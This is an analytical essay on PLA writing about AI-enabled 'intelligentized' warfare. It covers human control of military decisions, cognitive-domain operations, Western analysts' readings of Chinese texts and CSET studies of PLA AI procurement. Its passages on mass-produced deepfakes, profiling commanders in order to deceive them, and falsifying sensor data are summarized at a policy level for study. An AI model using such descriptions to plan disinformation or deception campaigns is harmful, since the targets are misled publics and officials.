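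Human review works better when there is time for it. In *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* ("World Weekly: A 'Turning Point' in Chinese and American AI?"), a Chinese state television report, Chen Gehui (2026) retells a story CNN broke that September. An intelligence analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo of an ordinary merchant ship, and US forces prepared to board the ship because they suspected it carried nuclear material. Just before the operation, officers rechecked the intelligence report and discovered that AI had helped write it.

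Governments have mostly dealt with the level where the writers disagree least. Chen recalls that in Lima in November 2024, the Chinese and American presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description of a broader agreement, reached in Shenzhen in November 2026, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Almost every arrangement in the table would count as involving humans. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but did not mention military use.

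### Present machines and future ones

The PLA's practical problem in 2023 was nearly the reverse of the one that worries Li Xu. According to the PLA Daily article that admitted in April of that year how little autonomy unmanned platforms had, the commander of a mixed formation has to operate a vehicle or aircraft, follow the battle, revise the plan and correct the drones, all at once. If the drones depend entirely on the commander, the formation can't keep up with the fighting. Unmanned platforms also differ from crewed ones in speed, in the terrain or altitude they can manage, and in technical standards, so it is hard to combine them in one formation.

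The same article distinguishes three degrees of teaming. A crewed unit may receive data directly from a drone's sensors, control its sensors and weapons as well, or also control its movement. More control is not always better. For example, an artillery or missile unit needs pictures from a distant scouting drone to aim and to check the damage, but flying the drone would distract the unit from its own job, so a control station in the rear should fly it. The article recommends software that handles repetitive calculations and alerts the commander when an important decision is needed. This kind of teaming is more modest than Li Minghai's, and its main constraint is human attention.

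Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng put the present and the distant future on one timeline in a 2021 book. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, a comparison of Chinese and Russian writing, describe its three phases:

- In the "germinating" phase, which peaks by 2030, AI handles routine tasks such as intelligence analysis.
- In the "developed" phase, around 2050, autonomous drones and small swarms fight increasingly outside their commanders' loop.
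- In the "mature" phase, at no stated date, artificial general intelligence takes charge of whole formations and independently designs and conducts operations.

On this timeline, the advocates of human command are right for now, but their opponents will eventually be right. The order of the phases is more useful than the dates, which Hu and Sun chose before ChatGPT appeared. The merchant ship case shows that intelligence analysis is not a safely "routine" place to start, because a system with no command authority can still set off an operation if commanders believe its reports.

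### Three targets under one name

Cognitive domain operations (认知域作战) are meant to change what enemy commanders, troops or citizens perceive, believe and decide. Some of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey consider them the most important part of intelligentized war. But they apply the idea to attacks on public opinion, on a commander's judgement and on the data that feed machines, and they often shift from one to another. Li Yi, in Iida's summary, begins with cultural communication and the guidance of public opinion and ends with the enemy commander's ability to decide. Dong Jianmin moves from controlling thoughts to controlling a command centre through computer code.

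Attacks on public opinion use propaganda and false news to weaken a population's support for its government or for the war. Puranen and Kukkola find that cognitive operations mainly target top decision-makers, but that Chinese authors extend the concept to the whole enemy population and to peacetime.

Another article on the PLA Daily page of April 2023 proposes targeting an individual enemy commander's judgement. Software would study his past decisions and preferences, then work out how to lure him into a choice that suits the PLA. The article suggests exploiting the anchoring effect, the tendency to cling to the first information one receives. Deceiving a general is one of the oldest methods in war, but AI would add a more detailed profile of him and a faster way to test which deception might work.

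An attacker can falsify what the enemy's sensors record, block access to it or tamper with the software that processes it, all without at first changing anybody's beliefs. Li Minghai expects the cloud brain to survive a cyberattack by quickly reconfiguring its network. That would help against broken connections, but not against false data that the system accepts as true. The merchant ship case shows how such an error could reach a commander, although no enemy had planted that one.

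A false radar track can take effect within seconds, and the attacker may see the result in the enemy's movements. A campaign to turn citizens against their government can take years, and its effect is hard to separate from everything else that influences opinion. Success in deceiving a radar is therefore poor evidence that the same army can change public opinion.

It also matters for the dispute over command. If Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen are right that machines will make the decisions, profiling the enemy's field commanders will lose much of its value, and data will become a better target. Political leaders and citizens will still be worth influencing, because the machines that run a battle won't decide whether their country surrenders.

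### "Winning without fighting"

Hopes for cognitive operations go back to Sun Tzu, who ranked subduing an enemy without battle above winning every battle. Zhu Xueling and Zeng Huafeng applied this idea to new technology in a PLA Daily article on "mental control operations" (制脑作战) on 17 October 2017, the day before Xi's congress speech on military intelligentization. The term 制脑 literally means control of the brain and follows the pattern of "command of the air". As Pollpeter and Kerrigan summarize the argument, cognitive warfare can win without fighting by sapping the enemy's morale and will.

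The reasoning is that a war ends when one side's leaders decide to stop, based on their beliefs about their chances, the likely losses and what is at stake. An attacker who could change those beliefs directly wouldn't need to destroy the army first. But leaders have good reasons to discount an enemy's messages, which is hard to do with battlefield defeats. A theory of mental control has to explain what would persuade them without such defeats.

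Li Minghai also claims that the algorithm game can bring victory without fighting, but by a different mechanism from mental control. The losing side could be thinking clearly and give up because it had calculated its odds correctly. Mental control would work by weakening its will, perhaps even when its odds were good. Evidence of better algorithms is therefore not evidence that mental control works.

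Pang Hongliang, an early advocate of intelligentized warfare, offers a more violent version. In *New Tech, New Concepts*, Takagi, a Japanese colonel, describes a scene from Pang's book in which a tiny robot, possibly disguised as a small animal, slips into the room of a president, legislator or military commander. At the right moment it threatens the target or the target's family with weapons, drugs or some unspecified form of mind control, and delivers its demands by text, voice or image. Meanwhile, false news prepares the public to accept the change of policy, because citizens who learned of the threat might turn against the attacker. Takagi cautions that the scene comes from Pang's book, not from an official plan. Apart from the mind control, the scheme is blackmail delivered by a robot. The victim's beliefs about the war may not change, and a successor or a well-guarded colleague could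 reverse the decision.

### From captured drones to brain weapons

Dong Jianmin cites an attack by thirteen drones on a Russian air base in Syria, in which Russian troops took control of six of the drones by electronic warfare. Dong calls this the prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain".

This is a poor example of mental control, though it does illustrate electronic warfare well. The Russians interfered with the machines, and Dong gives no sign that losing six drones, just under half of the force, changed the minds of the people who had sent them. The method also did not depend on AI. A drone can be taken over by radio because it accepts outside signals, and a more autonomous drone could rely on them less. Intelligentization might therefore make this attack harder and push attackers towards deceiving a drone's sensors instead.

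Other writers mean "brain control" literally. Tao Liang discusses technologies that read a commander's intentions or "inject" a consciousness into his brain. Dong Jianmin and Wang Ronghui both write of doing this with electroencephalograms (EEGs). But an EEG records the brain's electrical activity, usually through sensors on the scalp, and doesn't implant thoughts. Reading brain signals from a cooperative patient is also very different from controlling an enemy general at a distance.

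Lu Shaode claims that brain-control weapons already exist. He writes that the US military used one in 2007 to make a large number of Iraqi insurgents surrender, and that Russia has a "zombie gun" that controls thoughts and behaviour. According to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, his evidence is unnamed media reports. Such reports are far too weak to support so large a claim, especially as insurgents surrender for many ordinary reasons. Lu also predicts that high-technology attacks on the psychology and thinking of soldiers and the public will become the key to victory. If those attacks require brain-control weapons, his winning mechanism depends on weapons he hasn't shown to exist.

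Generative AI makes the idea much more plausible, at least where public opinion is the target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* reports on an August 2023 paper by Josh Baughman of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. Baughman found PLA media discussing the mass production of false news, pictures and videos to divide a society and discredit or even topple its government. He said that China could already produce such material on an enormous scale. He also found PLA media predicting personalised phishing, which could reach an individual officer or official.

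His judgement about what an army can produce was reasonable even for the models of 2023. AI-generated text and video remove the labour that once limited propaganda, but its effect still depends on whether people are willing to believe it. Flooding a country with forgeries might make its citizens distrust everything they see, which could paralyse a government that needs public support. It could also backfire on an attacker who hopes to win without fighting, because the enemy would have to believe the attacker's threat of what will happen if it doesn't give in.

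## What Western analysts infer from these writings

Baughman inferred what China could do from what PLA media discuss, a kind of inference every foreign analyst of this literature eventually has to make. Two American research organisations have tried to make it systematically. CNA used newspaper essays, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used technical journals and records of what the PLA tries to buy.

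### Inferences from the press

Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched Chinese official media for the terms "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare", from the day of Xi's congress speech in October 2017 to 1 December 2020. They coded the resulting 52 articles by theme. Of these, 31 mentioned data, algorithms or computing power, slightly fewer than mentioned human-machine teaming, and 11 mentioned ethics. Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that the articles come from the press rather than research journals, that the writers' opinions may not match what the technology can do, and that the articles may not reflect the systems the PLA is building.

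Pollpeter and Kerrigan mainly infer that the PLA has not agreed on what intelligentized warfare is. The articles support this well, because their authors disagree about whether machines may choose targets and so can't all be describing an agreed doctrine. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also expect the PLA to adopt AI while the debate goes on, because AI is useful, Xi has ordered it and military technology in general is moving that way. That forecast has held up, but the 52 articles add little to it, since an analyst could have made it from Xi's speech alone.

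The inference about first strikes is weaker. Some PLA authors write that AI favours whoever attacks first, and China's strategy of "active defence" already leaves room for a first strike. Pollpeter and Kerrigan conclude that the PLA may try to strike first with autonomous systems in a war with the United States. But an author who thinks AI favours the attacker may just fear being attacked. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also found no discussion of how a first strike might escalate a war. In a sample of 52, that is weak evidence that PLA authors have overlooked the danger, and Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei described it in 2020.

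Western analysts expect cognitive warfare to involve more propaganda and disinformation, and more attacks on the data and software behind an enemy's AI. They also think it might mean a bigger role for the Strategic Support Force, which then ran the PLA's space, cyber, electronic and psychological operations. By June 2024 the PLA had split that force into three. The wider forecast may still be right, but essays about future war are evidently a poor guide to how the PLA will organise itself.

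Pollpeter and Kerrigan also see a possible opening for international rules. In October 2019 Yuan Yi proposed in the PLA Daily that a major power should be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. But Pollpeter and Kerrigan also report that the Chinese government told the United Nations in 2018 that it was interested in banning only weapons that operate with no human control, and that nobody should restrict the development of AI technology. Yuan could publish a proposal that accepted far more limits than his government did, so his article is weak evidence of what China would sign.

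### The view from the technical journals

CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), by Ryan Fedasiuk, covers 58 journal articles written by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics between 2016 and 2020. Fedasiuk used journals because high-level plans are a poor guide to actual development, and sceptics can dismiss leaders' statements as "cheap talk". The writers expected AI to make it easier to find, track and hit targets. They also thought it would undermine strategic stability, and their greatest fear was that American AI would overwhelm China's air defences or leave China too little time to respond to an attack. They reported shortages of data, of advanced chips, and of people with the technical skills and security clearances to use them.

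Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, repeated the exercise with 130 articles from 2020 to 2022. He told Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, that he had heard from people in government and business that China cares less than the United States about the risks of AI, but was never satisfied with their reasons for believing it. So he spent about six months reading what Chinese defence experts write. He concentrated on the 59 articles that discuss obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of these, defence-industry authors 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the remaining 11 give no author affiliation.

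The obstacles affect every step from the sensor to the weapon:

- The PLA is short of data for training its systems. It has not fought a war for more than four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy add that some military data exists only on paper.
- Chinese companies make many kinds of sensor, but the vice chairman of the industry's own alliance rates their quality well below that of the best foreign ones. Other authors single out underwater sensors as too weak.
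- Communication links are too slow and too easy to jam. Drones record more video than the links can carry, and underwater vehicles can barely communicate over long distances at all.
- Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and the PLA lacks common standards for trying. A drone that works alone also has to work as part of a swarm.
- Operators may not trust a system that can't explain its advice. Some authors have the opposite worry, that operators will rely on it too much.

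Some of the remedies conflict. A few authors want to give drones more autonomy so that they depend less on fragile radio links, but testing and trust matter more when nobody can correct a drone's mistakes. Like Jia and Wang, these authors thought AI was good only for narrow tasks, which is much less true now. The complaints about data and communications have lasted better, because improved models don't create combat records or stop an enemy from jamming a radio.

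Journal and newspaper writers agree on much of what AI is supposed to do, including shortening the OODA loop, but disagree most about risk. Some of the newspaper writers treat the first strike as an advantage to exploit, while most of the scholars Bresnick cites fear more preemptive attacks, arms races and wars that are harder to contain. Search terms probably explain part of the difference. Bresnick looked for articles that combined AI or machine learning with words such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon", and people who write about deterrence tend to worry about stability. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's terms favour writers who already believe that intelligentized warfare is coming. Neither sample can show how common either attitude is in the PLA.

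### Learning from the Americans

Much of this literature is about the United States. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng 2025) examines 140 academic articles from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their Chinese titles. Ninety of them mention the United States, which is named more often in the sample than all other countries combined. Chinese writers see the country as a benchmark, a model and a source of alarm. In 2016, for example, Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University wrote that an army that falls behind in intelligentization may never catch up, because a war may not leave it enough time.

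Zeng found very little caution in these articles. One exception is a warning by Li Hao and Du Yanbo that hasty reforms based on a vague idea of AI could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Bresnick found that 59 of his 130 articles described obstacles. This can fit with Zeng's finding because an author can list what the PLA lacks and still want it to hurry, as many of Bresnick's authors did.

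An article on drone swarms may therefore describe American plans more than Chinese ones, and its account of the American plans may be inaccurate. Fedasiuk found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated projections. He compared this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American officials feared a Soviet lead in missiles. American analysts can likewise overestimate Chinese military AI if they treat a Chinese author's forecast as an actual programme.

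Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), an early report on Chinese military AI, drew on press articles, government plans, and academic and technical publications. She called it an initial baseline, not a comprehensive account. In a 2021 article for the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, she argued that the PLA could take its own path with AI instead of following the American one. Zeng's evidence of imitation doesn't rule this out, because an army can copy another's projects and use them differently. But word counts can't show which path the PLA is taking, because that depends on how it trains, commands and equips its forces.

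Puranen and Kukkola's December 2025 comparison identifies core assumptions in Chinese texts and sets them beside Russian ones. This is a good way to find ideas peculiar to one country, since ideas that Chinese and Russian authors share can't be evidence of a distinctly Chinese path. But a list of core assumptions makes a literature look more unified than it is, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan's best-supported finding was how much the Chinese authors disagree.

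### How official the articles are

The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that an "internal Chinese military report" had revealed the PLA's emphasis on stealth, drones and advanced technology in air warfare. The report was an essay by Chai Shan that the PLA Daily had published openly the previous September. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, which translated the essay, said it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy".

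The institute's description is defensible if "orthodoxy" means that the editors of the PLA's own newspaper found the essay acceptable, but not if it means that the PLA has adopted Chai's views. The same newspaper also printed Li Minghai's hopes for the algorithm game, Hu Jian's doubts about theories that fail in exercises, and several incompatible accounts of what machines should decide. Bresnick notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. Pollpeter and Kerrigan claim only that the articles may reveal issues the wider Chinese military community is considering.

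The authors may also not know what the PLA is building. Many of those in Bresnick's sample work outside the PLA, researchers inside it may not have access to the latest programmes, and those who do are unlikely to be free to discuss them. Censorship distorts the sample further, because authors may leave out criticism to protect their careers and the state may remove whole publications. Bresnick acknowledges these limits but argues that the authors have little reason to mislead their readers deliberately, since they are writing for other Chinese defence experts, and that their complaints are still informative in such a closed system.

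Bresnick's reply addresses deliberate deception better than self-interest. Because openly criticising the PLA is risky, he also counted recommendations as evidence of weakness. When an author urged China to develop a technology, he inferred that the PLA needs it. That is a sensible way to read a censored literature, but defence engineers benefit from describing gaps that more funding would close. The sensor official who complained about quality, for instance, also wanted the government to fund companies that develop materials for advanced sensors.

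An idea in these writings deserves more weight when it also appears in more authoritative material. One example is the hope of paralysing an enemy's operational system. The US Defense Department describes "multi-domain precision warfare" as the PLA's core operational concept, in which AI helps to find weak points in that system and strike them. By this account, the PLA holds the idea independently of the essays on winning mechanisms. The claim that machines will one day make strategic decisions has no similar support, and official Chinese statements on human control suggest the opposite.

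### What the PLA buys

Purchases are harder to dismiss as talk because they require spending money. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, collected 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public announcements of equipment contracts. The researchers searched the announcements for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and discarded false matches such as ordinary factory machinery, which left 343 contracts, or 1.9 per cent of those announced.

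CSET estimates that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion. If equipment took about 41 per cent of that, as it did in 2017, the last year with detailed figures, equipment spending was about $86 billion. The estimate assigns 1.9 per cent of this to AI, which gives $1.6 billion. Fedasiuk and colleagues treat the result as a minimum because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret.

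The estimate assumes that AI's share of the money equals its share of the contracts. Only 205 of the 343 contracts listed a price. These averaged $240,000, for a total of about $49 million, so almost all of the $1.6 billion is extrapolated. If AI contracts tend to be smaller than other equipment contracts, as they may have been while the technology was new, the method overstates AI spending, even though it is meant to give a minimum.

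For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to help select and translate the requests, then checked a large subset by hand. *China's Military AI Wish List* covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most vehicles and robots for later reports. It gives no counts by type, because many requests were vague or had several purposes. The documents are no longer online and the researchers withhold the references, so others can't easily check their interpretation.

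| Subject | Contracts in 2020 | Requests in 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned vehicles and swarms | 121 of 343, the largest group | Mostly outside the report, but one request was for control of more than 80 aircraft at once |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 | Many, especially for combining data from different sensors |
| Maintenance and supply | 38 | Outside the report |
| Information operations and electronic warfare | 29 | Deepfakes, profiling of targets, jamming |
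| Command and decisions | A lesser interest | Systems to support both strategic and tactical decisions |

The purchases broadly match the theory, since the PLA buys the drones, sensors and data tools that the essays call for. The growth in decision support between the two columns may not be real, because the 2020 figures cover signed contracts of every kind, while the later report covers only requests, and command was one of its chosen subjects. For the same two years, another CSET study counted 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that Chinese defence buyers had awarded. Dividing that by 9,000 doesn't give a success rate, because one purchase can produce several notices before anyone signs a contract.

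The PLA also spends money on things that interest the theorists less. Maintenance and supply accounted for more of the 2020 contracts than information operations and electronic warfare combined. The later requests include many for AI to help find submarines by interpreting sonar, mapping ocean temperatures and learning the normal background noise of the sea. The essays in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey mention the deep sea mainly as somewhere for machines to operate or lie in wait. Probasco and colleagues link these requests to the American lead in submarines, which could matter greatly in a war over Taiwan. That lead explains the requests better than any general theory of intelligentized warfare.

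The requests related to cognitive operations support the more practical ideas in the literature. One was for a system to collect video, sound, pictures and text in at least ten languages, build a library of fake samples and swap the faces in videos. Another was for a language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse targets. Probasco and colleagues report no requests for the brain-control weapons that Lu Shaode described. Some of the deepfake equipment was for Tibet, so the PLA may want to use it on people inside China as well as on foreign enemies.

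The PLA's purchases show what it is interested in more clearly than why. Probasco and colleagues write in their summary that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps, though they later say only that this may be one of its reasons. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article that proposed using AI to compensate for the "five incapables", the PLA's own phrase for officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. The PLA's self-criticism makes the motive plausible, but many other armies want the same software, including some that trust their officers more.

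Most of the requests were for small sums, and many allowed only three to six months for the work. Probasco and colleagues interpret them as experiments, and can't tell which produced systems that work or that the PLA has adopted. An army that has decided AI matters, but not yet how to fight with it, would be expected to run many small trials, although the PLA could also be keeping larger orders secret.
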